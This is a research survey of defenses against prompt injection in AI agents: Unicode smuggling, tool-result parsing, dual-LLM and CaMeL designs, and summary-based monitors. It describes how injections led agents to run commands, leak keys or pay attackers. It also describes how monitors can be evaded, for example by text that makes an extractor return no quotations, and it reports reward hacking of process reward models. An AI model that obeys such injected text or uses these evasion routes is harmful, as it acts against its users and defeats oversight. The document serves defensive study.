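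GitHub had earlier dealt with a related problem, invisible characters that change the order in which a screen displays text. Languages such as Arabic and Hebrew sometimes require these characters, but in code they can make a line appear to do one thing while the computer does another. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced an alert for them. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), the general problem is that two different lines of code can look the same on a screen. An editor may also start a new line at a character that the compiler, the program that translates the code, doesn't recognize as a line break. If that character separates a comment from a safety check, the check appears on its own line, but the compiler treats it as part of the comment and ignores it. The remedy is for the editor and compiler to recognize the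 same line breaks.

A warning about hidden characters doesn't catch visible look-alikes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, showed that replacing one letter with a look-alike could change a web address in a code contribution without reviewers noticing. In *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), he wrote that GitHub's hidden-text warning did not help with this case and that GitHub was working on a fix. heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* reports that an automated check offers a remedy.

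Text can also be hidden in ways that don't depend on Unicode. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a mathematics quiz as a PDF. The page displayed five main questions and an optional challenge, but the file's extractable text contained another problem. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the hidden problem anyway. Removing tag characters would not help here, because the hidden problem used ordinary letters that the page didn't display.

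Vendors still disagree about who should remove hidden characters. In 2025, after a report that hidden text could make Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp leak a secret key, Sourcegraph quickly fixed the flaw by cleaning the input. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, which describes the flaw, adds that OpenAI seemed to be the only model vendor that removed tag characters before they reached its models. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the security researcher vict0ni described calendar invitations with ordinary-looking titles and hidden text that Gemini would read. Google dismissed the finding and left the risk to users, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (October 2025).

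BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as arguing that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person. Google added that a fix would not make users less prone to such deception. That may be true of someone who would believe a false invitation anyway, but not of a careful user who checks the original invitation, where the false text isn't visible. The argument is also weaker for an assistant that can act by itself, since the hidden text may cause harm without anyone believing it.

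### How much the disclosures can establish

A working demonstration proves that a particular product had a flaw at a particular time and that someone could exploit it under the test conditions. It can't show how many products have the flaw or how often attackers use it. Researchers choose their targets and mostly publish what worked. Trail of Bits calls image-scaling attacks widespread based on its own tests, but a list of successful attacks doesn't show how many products the attacks failed on.

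Whether hidden instructions work can depend heavily on the conditions. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes a February 2026 demonstration with skills, instruction files that give an agent extra abilities. The researcher added hidden instructions to a copy of a security skill from OpenAI's collection. With automatic command approval on, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed them and ran a command. When the researcher repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden characters and refused, but the Claude website had no such protection for skills when the researcher checked it.

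The same researcher scanned OpenAI's collection and a public one for hidden text. Some files contained invisible characters, mostly from ordinary emoji and a few test cases for security scanners, but none seemed to contain malicious instructions. This suggests the attack was rare in those two collections at the time. The scan is weak evidence about private projects or attacks that use visible text. The researcher notes that plenty of malicious skills already exist, so attackers may have had no need to hide.

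Models also differ in how readily they obey hidden text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models from two providers. Without tools, they complied with invisible instructions in at most 17% of cases. Tool access made compliance much more likely because a model could run code to decode the characters. Giving an agent more abilities can therefore make it more tolerant of encoded input, even if nobody changes the software that prepares that input.

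### Making normalization work as a defense

*Reverse CAPTCHA* recommends removing tag characters and suspicious invisible sequences before text reaches the model. This is normalization, and in this case it is safer than leaving the text unchanged. Whether it works depends mainly on who or what reads the cleaned text and how the cleaning is done.

As in the fence example, the checker and the model should read the same version of the text. A human reviewer should see the cleaned text if the model reads that, or a display of the hidden characters if it reads the original. The programs that normalize the text should also use the same version of Unicode. The Unicode Consortium guarantees stable results only for characters that both versions define, so an older program may leave a new character alone while a newer one rewrites it.

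The order of steps must also be fixed. paultendo reports in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the Consortium's look-alike table replaces 31 characters differently from NFKC. For those characters, the result can depend on which step runs first, so two components that apply the same steps in different orders could produce different text.

Removing hidden characters once may not be enough. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives an example from the programming language Java, which stores each tag character as two halves. If a complete hidden character sits between a loose first half and a loose second half, deleting it joins the loose halves into a new hidden character, much as "aabb" became "ab" in the earlier example. AWS recommends deleting loose halves and repeating the process until nothing changes. Python stores text differently,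 so a single pass is enough there.

Layered encoding raises the same issue. An attacker can encode an instruction as a string of apparently random letters, then encode that string again. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, tested a scanner that caught look-alike and zero-width characters but missed instructions in two common encodings. For text encoded several times, the study recommends decoding until the text stops changing and scanning again after each step, but it didn't test layered encodings.

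Joining two normalized strings can also produce a string that isn't normalized. This can happen when the first ends in a letter and the second begins with a combining accent. A system that normalizes a user's message and a tool result separately should therefore normalize again after joining them into one prompt.

These precautions have drawbacks. Deleting tag characters turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, which AWS considers a minor loss for most businesses. AWS also offers a stricter guardrail that blocks messages containing such characters instead of cleaning them, and advises customers to test it on their normal traffic for false alarms. Code needs particular care because the exact characters in a program's quoted text may matter, so the Unicode Consortium recommends that programming languages never silently normalize that text.

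*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) proposes that a system inspect both the raw and the cleaned text, record what the cleaning removed, and raise an alert if the raw text contained control characters or invisible formatting. The system would also ask for approval when risky characters appear near code or database queries. An operator could then notice an attempted attack that cleaning alone would erase, but alerts on every invisible character would also flag legitimate emoji and Persian text. The scanner in *Scary Agent Skills* reduces these false alarms by treating long unbroken runs of tag characters as serious and scattered ones as probably harmless.

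Advice to normalize text is easier to find than measurements of how much it helps. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) comes close to providing one, for a detector of AI-written text that has to handle look-alike and invisible characters. Its cleaning procedure replaces look-alikes from a prepared table, standardizes punctuation, removes accents and invisible formatting characters, and tidies spaces. Running it a second time changes nothing. Cleaning text just before the detector read it was an effective defense, but cleaning the training data as well removed the altered examples from which the detector could learn. The final version therefore trains on raw text and cleans only the text it later has to classify. Because the detector only returns a label, removing accents does relatively little harm. It would do more harm to an agent that has to quote, translate or edit the same text.

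Two models may still read the same cleaned text differently, possibly because they split it differently into tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, found that splitting identical text into different tokens can change a model's behaviour. People who only submit text don't usually control how a product splits it, but a monitor and an agent may use different methods. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing whether the safety check and the production model handle invisible characters and look-alikes the same way when splitting text into tokens.

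## Benchmark trials: language models as parsers between tools and agents

Deleting hidden characters does not remove an instruction written in ordinary words. For example, a visible instruction in a calendar entry to forward the week's emails passes through any Unicode normalizer unchanged. An agent that looks up the day's appointments receives the instruction in the same block of text as the times and room names, and may carry it out.

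Some developers put an LLM parser between the tool and the agent so that the agent receives only the facts it needs. This could defend against prompt injection, since the injected text may never reach the agent. But the parser is also a language model and reads everything the attacker wrote, so it could become a new target.

### Asking for as little as possible

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) starts from the observation that tools return more data than agents need. An agent emailing a colleague needs only an email address, but a contacts tool may also return a phone number, a postal address and a comments field, any of which could contain an injection. The data an agent does need usually has a predictable format and range. An age, for example, is a number between 0 and 120, so an instruction wouldn't fit.

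Their method works as follows:

1. When the agent decides to call a tool, a model lists the data it expects, the format of each item and any limits on its value. The tool hasn't replied yet, so nothing in the reply can influence the list.
2. When the reply arrives, a model extracts only the items on the list and writes "None" for any it can't find. The agent sees the extracted items instead of the reply.
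3. Some tasks need long free text, such as an email to summarize. A second module shows such text to a model and watches whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the system either rejects the text or has a model remove the words that triggered the call.

Yu and colleagues call the first two steps ParseData and the third CheckTool. They tested each alone and both together, in either order.

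### The trial on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark gives an agent everyday office tasks and plants injections in the tool results. Its 97 tasks cover banking, the chat service Slack, travel, and a workspace with email, calendar and files. It records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the injected task. Yu and colleagues used three models and three of the benchmark's standard attacks. The strongest is written to look like an important message from the user.

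| Model | Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | none | 61.86% | 26.45% |
| | ParseData | 54.64% | 4.53% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.45% | 0.53% |
| | CheckTool, then ParseData | 44.33% | 0.32% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | none | 49.48% | 22.23% |
| | ParseData | 38.14% | 1.69% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 28.87% | 0.00% |
| | CheckTool, then ParseData | 27.84% | 0.21% |
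| Qwen3-32b | none | 83.51% | 29.82% |
| | ParseData | 63.92% | 2.00% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 45.36% | 0.11% |
| | CheckTool, then ParseData | 37.11% | 0.00% |

Average attack success was below 1% for every combined version. The published averages are slightly low because they include the run without attacks as a zero. Excluding that run, the worst combined version still averages 0.46%.

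Qwen3-32b completed 81 of the 97 tasks with no defense, but only 44 or 36 with a combined version. In a simpler defense, a model chooses the necessary tools in advance and the agent can use no others. With this defense, Qwen3-32b completed 72.16% of tasks, though the strongest attack succeeded 7.90% of the time.

Much of Qwen's loss came from CheckTool, which alone cut its completion rate to 42.27%. Yu and colleagues found that models that reason more tend to misclassify ordinary data as a trigger and delete it. ParseData, by contrast, improved with stronger reasoning. Giving ParseData the whole conversation raised Qwen's completion rate to 72.16% but lowered Llama's to 25.77%, apparently because the extra text confused the weaker model.

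The combined versions often completed more tasks under attack than without one. The mix of tasks is a likelier cause than the parser's filtering, which Yu and colleagues credit, because filtering can at best restore the no-attack result. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) counts 949 attack cases in AgentDojo. About 59% of these are workspace cases, while workspace tasks make up only 41% of the benchmark's 97 tasks. The completion rate of gpt-oss-120b also rose slightly under the mildest attack with no defense, so the parser can't be the whole explanation.

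Bhagwatkar and colleagues found other problems with AgentDojo's scoring. Some injections overwrite information the task requires, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete the task. Under one scoring rule, an agent that sends the right message fails if the recipient's inbox has gained more than one message. After they corrected such cases, the completion rate of an undefended GPT-4o agent under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. The runs without attacks are therefore a better guide to how much a defense reduces task completion.

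### What a format can keep out

The case for parsing is strongest for fields that allow few values. A yes-or-no field can carry only two messages, and a date field limited to one year can carry only 365 or 366. A 200-character field that accepts the characters used in ordinary English text can carry more than 10³⁹⁵ messages, including many instructions.

ParseData doesn't fully use this advantage, because its prompts only ask the model to follow the formats. Yu and colleagues describe no program that checks whether it did. If an injection gets the parser to write a sentence in the date field, that sentence reaches the agent. Ordinary code could easily reject a date field that doesn't contain a date. The prompt also tells the parser to ignore any instructions in the tool result, but injections are designed to defeat that kind of request.

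A format check can't catch a false value that has the right form. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a user who wants to pay a doctor. If the tool result contains an attacker's email address labelled as the doctor's, the parser extracts a well-formed address and the agent sends the payment there. CheckTool does not detect the attack, because the agent makes only the tool call that the user wanted.

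Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a related attack in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The attacker fills an untrusted field, such as the body of an email, with text that imitates the surrounding structure and looks like a separate email from a trusted sender. A conventional parser handles this text correctly because the email tool marks the attacker's punctuation as plain content. Language models often treated the punctuation as real structure anyway, even when the attacker used the wrong kind of bracket. On JSON data, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases across six models. This parser differential arises because the language model is more tolerant than the conventional parser.

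Choi and colleagues then added such forged data to AgentDojo. Against an agent using GPT-5.2 with no added defense, the benchmark's own injections succeeded 0.2% of the time, while the forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. The 0.2% rate also shows that low attack success on standard AgentDojo is weak evidence that a defense works, since a newer model may score almost as well without one.

The trials tested two ways of protecting the data itself. Deleting quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields cut the success of the JSON attack on GPT-5.2 from 41.8% to 3.0%. But correct answers without an attack fell from 84.8% to 67.9%, because web addresses and file paths need some of those characters. Adding a random code to the genuine field names worked equally well on JSON and barely reduced accuracy. In the full agent trial, however, 28.7% of attacks still succeeded.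 Many of these added a fake entry, such as a transaction, to a list, and the agent included it when calculating a total.

### Attackers who adapt

The three attacks in Yu and colleagues' trial were fixed templates that nobody rewrote to get past the parser. The average below 1% therefore measures resistance to those templates, not to an adaptive attacker. Tests of similar defenses suggest the difference can be large.

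Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a sanitizer, a language model that rewrites each tool result without the parts that look like injections. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 57.69% to zero, while the task completion rate without attacks fell only from 83.02% to 74.09%. They then attacked the sanitizer in stages on the Slack tasks, moving to a harder attack only when the previous one failed. The standard attack never succeeded. Templates that disguised the injection as trusted background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. An attacking model that was told about the defense and had ten rounds to improve its attempts raised the total to 30%.

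*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test for ten defenses. Its attacking model isn't told which defense is in use. Its only feedback is how many times each attempt succeeded, and it has six rounds to improve. With a GPT-4o-mini agent as the target, it raised the attack success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a language model that removes injections from tool results, and from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences.

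One of the attacks that got past PIGuard looked like an ordinary bill. It contained only a payee account, an amount and a notice that the account had changed, with no sentence that read as an order to the agent. The agent paid the attacker. ParseData would probably have passed on the same account number, since an agent needs one to pay a bill.

Attacks also succeed more often when the user leaves the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking an agent to do everything on an online to-do list. In Ma and colleagues' test of PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2% of such cases, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything. CheckTool would have trouble with these tasks even without an attacker, because a genuine to-do list should trigger tool calls.

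Yu and colleagues' parser would not necessarily fail this often, because it discards more than a sanitizer does. A field that truly accepts only dates has no room for a persuasive paragraph. The risk is greatest where the parser must pass on free text or choose between a true value and a false one.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the agent

A stricter approach assumes that an injection will sometimes fool the model that reads it, and limits what can happen next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six such designs. In one, a separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An injection can make the model misclassify a malicious file as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same result by sending a real invoice.

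The more general *dual-LLM* design has a privileged model that plans the work and calls the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's results by name, as in "send the message to the address found in step 2", and ordinary code fills in the address. An instruction hidden in the address therefore can't influence the privileged model, but that model also can't change its plan in response to what the quarantined model found.

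Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) relax this rule in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model may send the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. They built three agents this way and tested them with and without the protection.

| Agent | What the privileged model receives | Attack success, unprotected → protected | Tasks completed, unprotected → protected |
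|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Scores for each product review | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | Time slots from a fixed list | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | Bug category, file and line numbers | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

Jacob and colleagues also used fixed attacks, but their attack success rates of zero depend less on the choice of attack. The providers' structured-output features enforce the types, so no wording can get a sentence through to the privileged model. The restriction did not reduce successes in the two tasks where a few numbers or time slots were enough, but it reduced them by a third in bug fixing, where much of the useful information is in the written description of the bug.

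The types also need limits. Jacob and colleagues keep lists short because a long list of permitted values could encode a message. A whole number with no maximum could in principle do the same, so numeric fields should have a limited range.

Well-typed values can still be false, and Jacob and colleagues exclude this problem from their guarantee. For example, a malicious bug report could direct the agent to the wrong file. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The agent uses the median of each score, so a single dishonest review has little influence, but many could still mislead it.

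### CaMeL and the price of tracking data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the dual-LLM design. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before anything reads untrusted data. As the program runs, a quarantined model extracts values from tool results. The system labels each value with its origin and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. For instance, it might refuse to send money to an account number that came from an email.

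*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of dual-LLM agents, concludes that an injection can't add a tool call to the program. It can only make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong, which the program then uses. Choi and colleagues' forged data worked this way, and succeeded against CaMeL in 25.0% of cases with the policies turned off and 23.1% with them on. The policies hardly helped because a bug dropped a value's label when the quarantined model extracted it, so the software treated the LLM parser's output as clean.

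CaMeL's strict mode stopped all of these attacks. It also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted answer determines which branch of the program runs. But in this mode the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Ma and colleagues likewise found that CaMeL was the most effective of their ten defenses overall, but that it reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

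CaMeL also needs more preparation. Its program has to process a tool's output before any model has seen an example, so developers must describe the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) added these descriptions for every tool in its tests and describes this as a modest one-time job. Writing them would be harder for arbitrary web pages, which have no common format. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that planning everything first suits software engineering poorly, because programmers keep changing the plan after seeing test results.

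Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, because it would have needed extensive new ones. They cite an earlier trial on AgentDyn in which no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but the agent also completed no tasks. Attack success rates therefore mean little without task completion rates.

### Code that repairs model output

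All these designs depend on ordinary code that turns a model's text into values a program can use. Such code is common. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) reports that at Maitai, a company that routes and corrects its customers' requests to language models, about 21% of requests involved structured output and 33% tool calls. Von Hippel and Miyazono apply language-theoretic security to this code and argue that developers tend to extend it one feature at a time without considering what an attacker could do with it.

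One example is a program that asks a model for a person's name and age in JSON. The program tries to parse the reply, then coerces the result into the expected shape. If the reply is malformed, the program may report an error, produce no object, or produce an object with the right fields but undefined values, depending on its code.

An object with undefined values is the most dangerous outcome, because it looks valid to the rest of the program. Suppose a later rule refuses anyone younger than 18. In JavaScript, `undefined < 18` is false, so the rule doesn't refuse someone whose age is undefined, and the system unintentionally fails open. An attacker who can influence the model's reply, for example through prompt injection, only needs to make it malformed in a way that leaves the age undefined.

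A parser that repairs malformed input can also produce a plausible wrong value. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* cut off a tool call in the middle of the number 12, and one tolerant parser completed the call with the number 1. Strict parsers rejected the same text.

Von Hippel and Miyazono give examples of what could go wrong but no figures for how often attackers exploit such code. They base their case for stricter parsing on the long record of similar flaws in conventional parsers and compilers.

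One alternative is a strict *type contract*. The developer declares what each field may contain, and the program rejects any reply that doesn't comply. A contract can also set conditions across fields, such as requiring the start date to come before the end date. Von Hippel and Miyazono want the parser to return a clear error message so that the program can ask the model to try again. In a dual-LLM design, that message should go only to the quarantined model, because it could quote the faulty value and so expose the privileged model to untrusted text.

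*Constrained decoding* prevents malformed output. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step the software excludes every token that would break the required grammar, so the model can't leave out a comma or write a sentence where a number belongs. This removes most of the need for repair and prevents most wrong rejections of sound answers over bad formatting. The program still needs a strict parser afterwards, because a reply that reaches its length limit can stop before the closing bracket.

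Constrained decoding can also hide a problem that an error would have revealed. If an email contains no date and the grammar requires one, the model has to invent one. The grammar should therefore include a value for "not found", like the "None" in ParseData. Constrained decoding also does not ensure that a value is correct, so an attacker's account number passes as easily as the right one.

Even strict validation can fail if the monitor and the tool parse the call separately, as *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* found in tests with an attacker who knew the defense. The paper's remedy is to parse the call once, keep only the fields that the approved format allows, and give the tool the result instead of the original text.

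## Monitor tests: reading a summary or paraphrase instead of the original

A monitor that checks a single tool call can read exactly what the tool will receive. But the log of a whole day's work is often too long for a monitor to read, so another model shortens it first. In the earlier notation, the shortened log is *N(x)*, and the monitor never sees *x*. Giving the agent *N(x)* as well doesn't help here, because the agent has already taken the actions in the log, including any payment the summary omits.

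Cost is the most common reason for accepting this risk. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, worked with logs of office tasks that had a median length of about 28,000 tokens. To check its old logs against a new rule, a company would have to reread all of them. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give a different reason, which arose when Anthropic let its model Claude operate a computer. Some harm is visible only across many exchanges. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and one exchange may not show which.

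Privacy is another reason to use summaries. Sumers and colleagues wanted to find unexpected kinds of misuse without having people read large amounts of traffic that no classifier had flagged. Summaries help reviewers choose what to open, but they can still contain personal data, so Anthropic restricts access to them just as it does to the originals.

### Four ways to shorten a log

In the simplest design, a model reads the whole log and writes one summary. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) includes a prompt for this that tells the model to look for side tasks, sabotage and attempts to evade oversight, and to state whether any occurred. Naming these harms should help the model keep the relevant details, though it may drop evidence of other harms. The summary also includes the model's opinion, so if the agent's excuses have convinced the model, the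 next reader may get its conclusion without the evidence against it.

Nagarajan and colleagues try to keep opinions out of the summary, which they call a ledger. Their summarizer must record only facts, and it isn't given the rules that the monitor will later check. A ledger can still lose information. One merged ten purchases into a single line and dropped the amount that a spending rule depended on.

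A *running summary* suits live monitoring better. The model reads one chunk of the log, updates a summary of limited size, and moves on to the next chunk. It therefore has to select what to keep before it has read the rest of the log. A script the agent writes early on may look harmless until the agent runs it 200 steps later, when the summary may no longer mention it. A misleading passage could also have a lasting effect, since each summary builds on the previous one.

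Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested a running memory called MAGE on increasingly long conversations. Its safety rate, the benchmark's main score, fell from 78% to 55%. Their own system compresses the whole log at once and also gives the final reader the original. Its safety rate fell only from 79% to 76%. They suggest that MAGE overwrites weak early clues, which is plausible, but the two systems differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of overwriting. On three other benchmarks, MAGE was more accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned model in 11 of 12 comparisons.

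Anthropic's system for monitoring computer use summarizes in two stages. A model first reduces each exchange, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens about the user's intent and any real-world outcome. It then combines many of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on that person's usage. Either stage can lose information, and the second can't restore what the first dropped. The report therefore cites particular exchanges, and at launch human reviewers read these along with a random sample of others.

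Anthropic staff compared first-stage summaries with the originals for a sample of real use and internal attacks, and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. These figures don't measure how often a user trying to mislead the summarizer would succeed, and Sumers and colleagues give no detection rates for monitors with and without summaries. They withhold the exact prompt to make the summarizer harder to attack, so they evidently consider such attacks possible.

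The fourth design, *extraction*, selects passages from the log and passes them on verbatim. This avoids misleading rewording, but it may leave out context, and text in the log can still influence which passages the extractor picks. An extractor that types out its quotations could also miscopy them. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by numbering every step of the log. The extractor submits only step numbers, and the second model, the evaluator, receives the exact commands and outputs for those steps. An agent may be able to affect which steps are chosen, but it can't get the extractor to misreport their content.

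### Finding the evidence and judging it

Ben-Levi and colleagues tested their design on 1,037 logs in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a system-administration task along with a hidden malicious one, such as stealing passwords. The creators of these logs had revised the attacks to look less suspicious to three monitor models and removed the agent's reasoning. Ben-Levi and colleagues used six cheaper models as monitors and set the alarm threshold so that 5% of harmless logs would trigger an alarm.

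Among attacks with a labelled attack step, the weakest extractor picked that step in 64.9% and the best in 93.6%. The weakest extractor's evaluator therefore never saw the key step in about a third of these attacks. Ben-Levi and colleagues raised these rates by adding hints to the log. Ordinary code traced how steps were connected, for example when the agent wrote a file and later ran it, and security scanners flagged risky commands. Another model listed what the user had authorized. It read only the user's task, so the agent could not influence it. With these hints, the extractors found the labelled step in 90.7% to 98.6% of attacks.

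Finding the step was often not enough to catch the attack. With hints, the extractor based on Qwen3.6-Flash found the step in 96.9% of labelled cases, but the complete monitor caught only 51.8% of all attacks. An analysis of 1,200 failures without hints helps explain why. In 545 of them, the monitor fully recognized the harmful behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation or gave too low a score. Verbatim extraction preserves any misleading comments the agent put in its code along with the evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) likewise found that better retrieval of evidence can coincide with poorer interpretation of an agent's decisions.

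Ben-Levi and colleagues report that extraction monitors outperformed a monitor that judged the agent's actions in one pass, even without hints. But the extraction monitors had specially refined instructions and the one-pass monitor had a standard prompt, so the gain may not come from shortening the log. Extraction doesn't save much reading overall, because the extractor still processes the whole log, but it can save money on the evaluator, which reads far less. In two tests, upgrading only the evaluator gave at least 84% of the improvement in overall accuracy that came from upgrading both models.

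*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It tested two monitors on synthetic conversations, some with harmful requests that a user had split into innocent-looking parts and others with prompt injections. One monitor read the whole conversation so far and rated the agent's latest action. In the other, an extractor chose at least five verbatim quotations, and an evaluator saw only these and the user's first message. The table shows how much misuse each monitor caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

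| Monitor model | Type of misuse | Full conversation | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Split-up request | 94.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | Split-up request | 94.6% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 4 | Prompt injection | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.6 | Prompt injection | 99.9% | 98.8% |

Quotations weakened monitoring only slightly, except when Qwen3.6 monitored split-up requests. One would expect the most trouble with these requests, since the evidence is spread over many harmless-looking messages and the first message reveals only one part of the plan. For split-up requests, quotations made Gemma's first alarm more likely to fall between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm, but made Qwen's slightly less likely to. Pramod and colleagues caution that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of robustness to a deliberate attacker.

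Their software also fails open. If the extractor returns no quotations, the step gets the lowest suspicion score. This is a reasonable way to keep every step in a timing measurement, but in a deployed system, an agent could get the lowest score by writing text from which the extractor returns no quotations.

A similar rule caused a failure without any attacker. In its default mode, Qwen3.6 used up its output allowance on reasoning before it reached a score, and the software recorded the lowest score each time. This made one monitor no better than chance, although it separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly when the researchers turned reasoning off. The number of distinct scores also fell from 303 to 10, which an operator can detect without knowing which conversations are harmful.

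### When a summary beats the full log

Nagarajan and colleagues provide the most direct test of summaries. They used 900 logs from three agent benchmarks and gave a 12-billion-parameter model either the full log or a ledger of roughly 1,100 tokens, which was a plain narrative of the agent's actions written by the same model. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the monitor rates a random log that breaks a rule as more suspicious than a random log that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table also includes a separate test on 159 computer-use logs.

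| What the monitor checked | Full log | Narrative ledger |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden action, office tasks | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Rules that combine several facts, office tasks | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| One forbidden action, customer service | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| The same customer-service rules, without tool names | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Sabotage during computer use | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The ledger was significantly better on four of the eight sets of rules, and there was no significant difference on the other four. On the office rules that combine several facts, the small model reading the ledger even beat a 31-billion-parameter model reading the full log. With false alarms limited to 10%, the small model caught 60% of violations and the large model caught 45%. Most of this advantage came from one rule, which prohibited emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned.

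The ledger seems to help by organizing the evidence. When the small model had to list the relevant actions before judging a full log, the difference between using the log and using the ledger was no longer significant. But reading the full log takes about 30,000 tokens for every rule, compared with 2,100 for the ledger. Including the tokens needed to write the ledger, checking with it took about a fifth as many tokens as the full log for eight separate checks, but slightly more for a single check.

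A stricter format for the summary didn't make it more complete. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried a ledger with seven fixed sections. Across 611 actions that had a recipient, an amount or a file, the narrative summary kept that detail next to the action in 71% of cases, and the ledger in only 30%. Training the model to fill in the ledger raised this to 57%. The ledger had a section for the user's explicit constraints, which seems sensible. If a user has told an agent not to contact customers and the summary omits this, a monitor may not flag an email to a customer. The same could happen when an agent compresses its own context during a long task and the monitor reads the compressed version.

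A conventional script sometimes worked better than either kind of ledger. It listed each tool call and used fixed rules to pick out items such as email addresses and amounts, so excuses in the log could not change how it applied those rules. It scored 0.96 on customer-service rules about one forbidden action, although it had some details that the ledger's writer lacked. But it left out the user's messages, and it did no better than chance on customer-service rules that combine several facts.

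The ledgers did worst where the evidence was in bulky or free-form text. In the computer-use logs, most of the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which the summaries cut. Ledgers also did worse on two rules that depended on what a message said or whether the user had asked for something. In one benchmark where the user could also operate tools, ledgers often failed to record who had acted, which caused false alarms.

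These weaknesses matter more for detecting sabotage than for checking routine rules. The large model reading the full log was the best detector of covert sabotage in all three settings tested, and the ledger beat the small model reading the full log in only one. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to make the summarizer omit information. They recommend keeping the original logs.

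One version of the computer-use monitor read the original log whenever the summarizer reached its output limit, which happened in 9.4% of cases. It scored 0.84 and used about a quarter as many tokens as reading every log in full. Falling back to the original is a useful alternative to failing open or closed, because an attacker who overloads the summarizer only makes the monitor read more. The fallback doesn't help if the summary is short and fluent but incomplete.

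*Parsing the Stream* (2026) reports a larger gain from a structured view of 12 real agent transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86% on questions about the transcripts with the view and 51% with the raw logs. However, the researchers designed the questions alongside the view, and the test measured comprehension, not the detection of harm. No one yet seems to have tested all four designs on the same logs, or measured how often text written for the summarizer gets an attack past the monitor.

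### Paraphrase and the wording of an answer

A paraphrase, unlike a summary, is meant to keep all the content and change only the wording. Paraphrasing can make a grader more reliable if the original wording was influencing it. An ideal paraphraser would merge only answers that mean the same thing, which is the earlier condition for a safe normalizer.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured how much of the reward given by *process reward models* depended on style. These models score the individual steps of a solution instead of only the final answer. The researchers trained a small language model on competition mathematics with a process reward model as the only source of reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 during training, but the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%.

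They then had the trained model solve new problems and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 when they reworded the solutions. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. *Checking the Checkers* cites this figure as evidence that process reward models reward surface form over logic.

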